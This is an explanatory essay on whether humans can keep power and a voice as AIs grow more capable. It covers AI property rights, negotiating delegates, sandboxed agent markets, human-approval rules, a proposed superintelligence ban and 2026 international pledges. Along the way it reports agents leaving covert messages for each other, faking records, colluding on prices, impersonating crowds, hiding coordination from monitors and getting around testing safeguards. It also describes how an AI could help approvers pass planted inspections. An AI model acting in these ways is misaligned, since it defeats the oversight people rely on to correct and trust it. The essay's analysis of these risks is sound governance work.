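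AIs could also use the law to make humans give up property. Suppose a woman lives on $60,000 a year and owns land that is worth $10 million because AIs want it for solar panels. A 1% annual land tax would cost her $100,000 a year, so she would have to sell. England's enclosures offer some precedent. Parliament passed more than 5,000 enclosure Acts for England, many of which turned fields and commons that villagers had shared into private property. Many villagers lost access to land, but large landowners had no reason to fear losing theirs, and England industrialised.

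People who trust property rights answer that any group of AIs that changed the law this way would have to worry about other groups doing the same to them. They add that modern societies leave communities like the Amish alone even though others could use the land more productively. The worry about precedent is a good reason to doubt that AIs would confiscate what humans own. It is a weaker reason to doubt that they would tax all land, because a productive AI could easily pay the tax. Denying AIs the vote wouldn't necessarily prevent such a tax either, because wealthy AIs could fund lobbying and campaigns.

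### Rich owners with little control

People could lose control even if they kept their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humans to Europe's landowning aristocrats. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, but within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, in many countries peacefully.

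Millidge argues that the aristocrats fell behind because the fastest growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and most of that growth went to newcomers. The aristocrats could have kept up only by buying a share of everything. Investors still can't do that, because no fund owns part of every start-up, and the most successful new firms may need little outside money. Managers also know far more about a firm than its shareholders do, and the gap would be larger if the managers were AIs.

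If newcomers get even 1% of the original owners' share in each round of growth, that share halves after about 69 rounds. Millidge thinks real newcomers take much more than 1%, and that faster growth would bring the rounds closer together. This is similar to the case of the owner who let her AIs keep a tenth of the profit, except that it doesn't require anyone to be generous.

Kulveit also objects that it is hard to find any group that lost all its economic power but kept its political power. Patel finds it encouraging that laws from the 18th century still govern a company as large as Apple. Kulveit replies that governments have needed people's work the whole time, so Apple is weak evidence about a government that doesn't need it.

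Millidge thinks people might live far better than they do now while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Barnett suggested that such a peaceful handover might be good. Millidge would rather prevent it by not creating AIs that can earn money, copy themselves and pursue long-term goals independently, whereas Salib, Goldstein and Assadi would give some AIs of this kind bank accounts.

### Should an AI be a legal person?

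*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes making AIs legal persons. Each would own its trained parameters and the computers it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. The paper predicts that AIs would stay loyal to the arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another.

A common objection is that legal personhood for AIs could obscure human responsibility. Suppose an AI with $50,000 in the bank causes $10 million of damage. If only the AI is liable, its victims get half a cent for every dollar they lost. If its developer is also liable, the victims might get everything back. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because this status could let manufacturers escape liability.

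Salib and Goldstein see rights as a way to make AIs accountable. A court can fine an AI that owns something, but it can't deter one that already expects to be deleted. They also note that corporations own property and make contracts without being human. The law could hold developers liable alongside their AIs. But a developer who has to pay for an AI's mistakes will want to control it, which would reduce the independence the rights were meant to provide.

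It is also unclear who would pay to train AIs that keep their own wages. On AXRP, Filan asked whether the proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi answered that companies would have a commercial reason to solve alignment, because only an aligned AI would choose to hand over its earnings. Alternatively, the law could give the company a fixed share of the AI's earnings.

Filan pointed out that a company able to make an AI give away all its money could probably make it do anything else, so people wouldn't need property rights to protect them. Assadi agreed, as long as this control lasted forever. He expects the first AIs to be easy to align but thinks later generations may drift from what their makers wanted, and he would like property rights to be in place by then. He roughly estimates a 5–10% risk of an outcome like human extinction or slavery with such rights, and perhaps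 twice that without them. He says much of the remaining risk is that one AI could suddenly become powerful enough to need nobody else.

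## How could humans keep a voice?

Property rights for AIs might let people keep their land and savings, but would not give them a say in decisions. Other proposals try to do that directly. Some would give people better tools for bargaining, others would limit what AI agents may do without a person involved, and the most far-reaching would stop developers from building the most capable AIs.

### Delegates that bargain for people

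Someone who can't follow a thousand offers a minute could send an AI delegate that can. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) includes a design for one. You tell the delegate openly what you want, and it asks you about important points when it isn't sure what you would prefer. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate and returns with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be hard.

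An AI delegate would help people who are left out because they are slow or poorly informed, but only if it is loyal. Forethought considers loyalty an unsolved problem, because a system can learn to please its client in the short term instead of serving the client's interests. Claude users gave higher-than-average ratings to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues identified as risky, so a delegate trained on its clients' ratings might learn to negotiate deals that only look good.

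A delegate's loyalty also depends on who pays it. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson found that estate agents near Chicago left their own houses on the market about nine days longer than their clients' houses and sold them for nearly 4% more. An agent who keeps 1.5% of the price earns only $150 from an extra $10,000, so the agent gains by persuading the client to accept an early offer. An AI delegate that is free to use, and whose maker takes a commission from shops, would have a similar conflict of interest.

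The delegate must also resist manipulation by the other side, which might hide instructions in its messages or trick the delegate into revealing its client's lowest acceptable price. According to Forethought, the security that high-stakes negotiations need isn't possible today. It suggests starting with low-stakes matters, such as the temperature of an office.

Clients will find an AI delegate's disloyalty hard to detect, because they never see the better deal they could have had. A consumer organisation could test delegates with made-up negotiations in which the organisation already knows the best available result. This would catch careless or biased delegates, but perhaps not one that recognised the test.

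### People with weaker delegates

An AI agent that is loyal to its user can still get them a worse deal if the other side's agent negotiates better. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate sales as buyers and sellers. Some models got much better results for their users than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable deals.

Courts provide stronger evidence of how much a representative matters. For years, Philadelphia assigned one in five poor murder defendants to its public defenders, essentially at random, and the rest to court-appointed private lawyers. James Anderson and Paul Heaton found that, under the same law, the public defenders' clients were 19% less likely to be convicted of murder and 62% less likely to get a life sentence.

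Rich clients may have better delegates simply because they can spread the cost over more deals, even if they are no cleverer and care no more than other clients. Suppose a landlord with 1,000 flats pays $50,000 a year for an excellent negotiating agent, which raises each rent by $20 a month. The landlord gains $240,000 a year. Each tenant loses $240 a year, so none of them would spend $50,000 to prevent it. If all 1,000 tenants hired one equally good agent together, each would pay $50 a year.

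Another advantage of shared delegates is that groups with one delegate for everyone can do better than groups in which each person has their own. But a shared delegate has to decide whose wishes come first when its members disagree, and the members need a way to overrule or replace it. Unions already have this problem. A state could also provide everyone with a delegate, as it provides defence lawyers, though people would want a different one for a dispute with the state.

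A delegate can't do much for someone with nothing to bargain with. A skilled delegate can get a good price for a town's land if an AI-run company needs it, but has nothing to withhold if the company needs nothing from the town and can ignore its laws.

### Markets with walls

Delegates would do much of their work in markets with other agents, and Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for those markets. In their *sandbox economies*, agents trade in a controlled environment separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents get outside information only through vetted channels, and a person checks what they produce before it affects the real world. A sandbox can be closed, or it can be semi-permeable, which allows some controlled exchange with the outside.

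Having agents trade inside a sandbox would address harm that comes from the group rather than from any one agent, such as price fixing or the unnoticed appearance of a very capable collective. It could also make human checks practical. Suppose agents make a million deals a day and each check takes a person five minutes. Checking them all would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. If only 1% of the deals had effects outside the sandbox, about 100 people could check those.

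Any barrier meant to stop AI agents from communicating with each other would have to be hard to get around. OpenAI's agents found a way to leave each other messages even though they were meant to work alone. A market that lets agents trade with each other gives them a way to communicate from the start.

Identity rules would link each agent to a person or company accountable for it. Without them, one agent can pose as a crowd, as an agent did in the British tests.

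Identity also makes *reputation* useful. Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay seller offer matched sets of old postcards, some under his usual name and some under new ones. Buyers paid about 8% more when they saw the established name. An agent that can start again under a new name has much less to lose. Suppose an agent earns 20 a month from honest trade, can make 500 by cheating once, and needs two months to build up trust under a new name. Cheating costs it only 40 in lost trade. If it also had to forfeit a deposit of 500 for cheating, honesty would be the better choice, provided the market always caught the cheating.

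Some of OpenAI's agents faked records, so audits need records that agents can't fake. Market rules could also limit how far trouble spreads by capping what one agent may buy, charging for requests or pausing trade. At one cent each, the 2.4 million requests that agents made in Anthropic's job-queue experiment would have cost $24,000.

Stock markets offer some evidence that pauses work. On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes, and automated trading made the fall worse. A safeguard stopped trading on the main futures market for five seconds, and prices there then steadied and began to recover. But the pause covered only that market, and some individual shares kept falling until they briefly traded for a cent.

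### Who runs the market?

Tomašev and colleagues don't expect any one safeguard to be enough, so they propose four layers: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. They say this combination works if the layers tend to fail for different reasons. If each layer independently stops 90% of dangerous actions, only one in 10,000 gets past all four, but one in ten does if the same weakness defeats every layer. Using one model as trader, monitor and auditor would bring the share that gets through closer to one in ten.

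Someone also has to be able to impose the rules. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations by how much shared governance each has.

| Situation | Example | Who can impose controls |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own agents process its claims | The insurer |
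| Federated governance | Several companies' agents trade on one platform | The companies together, under agreed rules |
| Open environment | Agents meet strangers on the open internet | No central authority |

A sandbox economy would normally be federated, with different organizations running their own agents on a shared platform. An insurer that runs every agent in a system can change or stop them all if it dislikes how they behave, but on a shared platform it can do this only to its own. In an open environment, it can restrict what its agents do or help build public infrastructure and common standards. Reid and colleagues warn that agents in such systems might hide their coordination from monitors, take over shared infrastructure, or act faster than people can intervene.

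For each risk, the framework identifies who can act, or describes the gap if no one can, which helps a government decide where it needs a law. But it doesn't examine what happens when the humans break the rules they agreed to, and it only indirectly covers consumers' agents dealing with each other, though these are two of the harder cases for anyone relying on delegates.

The sandbox proposal's largest weakness is that agents and their owners might not use it. If deals outside were cheaper and faster, firms would have the same reason to leave as they have to drop human checks. A regulator could refuse to enforce contracts that agents made elsewhere, but then the regulator or the market's operator would hold a great deal of power. Even a well-run market doesn't represent people who have no say in its rules, so the town that wants to keep its water needs a seat on the body that decides what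 agents may buy.

### Reaching agreements and checking them

People have to agree to change such rules, and they are often slow to do so. Forethought sketches several tools that might help. In one, an AI privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, works out where they agree and disagree, proposes a next step, and tries again if they object. Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", an early version of this tool, wrote group statements on political questions for people in Britain in 2024. They preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

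For negotiations, Forethought would add a neutral mediator that hears both sides' secrets and reveals neither. But people may gain by lying even to a perfectly neutral mediator. Suppose a seller has a private minimum price and a buyer a private maximum, and each price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that, if the mediator can't subsidise deals or force anyone into them, it does best by arranging a sale only when the buyer's maximum is at least 25 above the seller's minimum. About 44% of the sales that would benefit both sides then don't happen. These are the least valuable ones, so the two sides lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

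A mediator that could check private figures instead of asking for them would escape this limit. Forethought proposes such *confidential monitoring* for promises too. Two AI developers might each let an inspecting AI read their training records if it could report only whether they have kept their agreement. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing similar devices for weapons inspections, which would measure a warhead's plutonium and show only a green or red light. They built prototypes but never put them into use. Each side has to trust that the device does nothing else, which would be much harder to establish for a large AI model.

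A third tool, an AI arbitrator, would settle disputes cheaply. It would read the contract, collect evidence from both sides, explain its decision and perhaps release money held in escrow. Either side could pay to appeal to a person. This would help with the commitment problem, since people can risk more deals if they can afford to enforce them. According to Forethought, AI can already do basic versions of most of this, but it can't handle conflicting digital evidence about what happened in the real world. Nobody can yet verify that an AI arbitrator is neutral. Either the courts would also have to recognise its decisions, or the contract would have to enforce itself.

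All these tools also work for harmful agreements. Forethought warns that they could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup, especially if the discussions are secret. It expects some versions of the tools to do more good than harm, partly because everyone else could use them to organise against such groups. Still, sellers in Anthropic's pricing game began to collude almost as soon as they had a private channel, whereas organising the public means bringing together millions of people who barely know they share an interest.

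### Keeping people in chosen decisions

People might want an agreement that certain decisions always need a person's approval. A firm or state that adopted this rule alone could lose out to faster rivals, but nobody would lose ground if everyone adopted it. The rule could cover only decisions that are hard to reverse, such as using a weapon, selling a city's water supply or changing who can shut an AI down.

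The EU's AI Act already requires two people to separately confirm a match made by certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither announced a way to check that the other was keeping to the agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated their principle in November 2026, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports, and called for talks on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

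Checking matters because firms can profit from cheating. In the example of the two brokers, a fine of 2 million kept both firms honest because the regulator always caught a cheat. A broker gains 1 million by dropping approval, so a regulator that catches half of all cheats needs a fine above 2 million, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 10 million. Neither broker could earn more than 4 million a year, so a broker fined over 10 million might go bankrupt instead of paying.

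Nobody can fine a great power for dropping human approval, but its rivals can respond by dropping it too. With the brokers' payoffs, a state that cheats gains 1 a year until its rival notices, and loses 2 a year once both have dropped human approval. If the rival notices after one year, cheating is worthwhile only for a state that values next year less than a third as much as this one. If the rival takes five years to notice, cheating is worthwhile for any state that values each year less than about 80% as much as the year before. It could be worthwhile even for a more patient state if five years of faster decisions gave it a lead that its rival could never close.

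To tell whether people are really deciding, an inspector can first check whether they had enough time. If an approval takes at least 20 seconds, one person can give at most 1,440 in an eight-hour day, so a firm with 50 approvers can give at most 72,000 and can't honestly report half a million a day.

Inspectors could also plant requests that any attentive person would refuse. Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. Suppose a careful approver refuses 80% of planted requests, while a careless one refuses 3% of all requests at random. If inspectors plant ten requests and an approver must refuse at least five to pass, the careful approver passes more than 99% of the time and the careless one passes less than once in 100,000 tests. A firm might have an AI spot the planted requests and tell the approver which to refuse, so inspectors would have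 to watch some approvers work.

For commercial decisions, the simplest method may be to require human approval at the point where the decision takes effect. A stock exchange could reject any large order without a licensed person's signature, and a land registry could do the same for large sales. No firm could then get ahead by skipping the signature. Military decisions don't pass through a shared institution, and other states can't tell from a missile in flight whether a person approved the launch. To check, states would need access to each other's command systems, which they guard more closely than almost anything else.

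Mitchell and colleagues warn that even honest approval can be meaningless if the approver no longer understands the work. A rule for all competing firms could require approvers to have training and time to think before they sign. Since every firm would bear the cost, none would have a reason to cut the training or the time.

### Banning the most capable systems

All of this takes time to build, and AI is improving quickly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says the bill would permanently ban systems that outperform humans in most cognitive domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

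A bill from Sanders and Casar would require developers to stop work immediately on AI trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary of the bill, people who break the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The bill has not become law.

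Critics object that the bill would ban too much. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points to its list of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. Nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with even one of them. One trait is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. One argument for the list is that a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed might come too late to enforce. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

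The limit of 10²⁵ operations is low by current standards. OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023. A training run at the limit would take about 2,900 Nvidia H100 chips 100 days if each chip ran at 40% of its top speed, or fewer chips of a newer model. A run 50 times as large would need about 145,000 H100s for the same time. The largest projects are therefore much easier to find than those just above the limit, which matters for any agreement that has to cover other countries.

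An American pause without an international agreement might not last. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese and about three months behind the leading American models. Chinese developers would catch up about three months into a pause if they kept up their pace, but they might slow down if they have relied on copying American advances. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence anywhere in the world.

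The bill mainly addresses the danger that AIs become too capable to control. It would do less to keep people from losing influence to existing AIs, because a pause on development doesn't stop firms from putting current models in charge of more work. A group of agents might also be able to disempower people even if no single member could, and a court would have to decide whether such a group counts as one system.

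### What governments and companies have promised

International statements in autumn 2026 proposed less and relied on governments and companies to act voluntarily. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards.

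The Paris Call followed on November 9. The leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which contains the full text. Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to support outside testing "where appropriate". They also promised to have ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promised to share information about serious incidents.

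The shutdown promise is the most relevant to keeping a human voice, since people need to be able to stop AIs they can't persuade. It doesn't cover copies outside a developer's control, such as models that others have downloaded. The call sets no penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the call contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

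Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to create a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about accidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). No country is obliged to act on his request. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor would have to start the negotiations.

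The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. In September, President Donald Trump had several top executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation.

According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured trying to slow down if other countries did. These offers resemble the agreement that Critch and colleagues suggest for institutions, in which each side cooperates once it knows the other will. Credible inspections could give developers that knowledge, but the countries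 with the most advanced AI would have to let the inspectors in.
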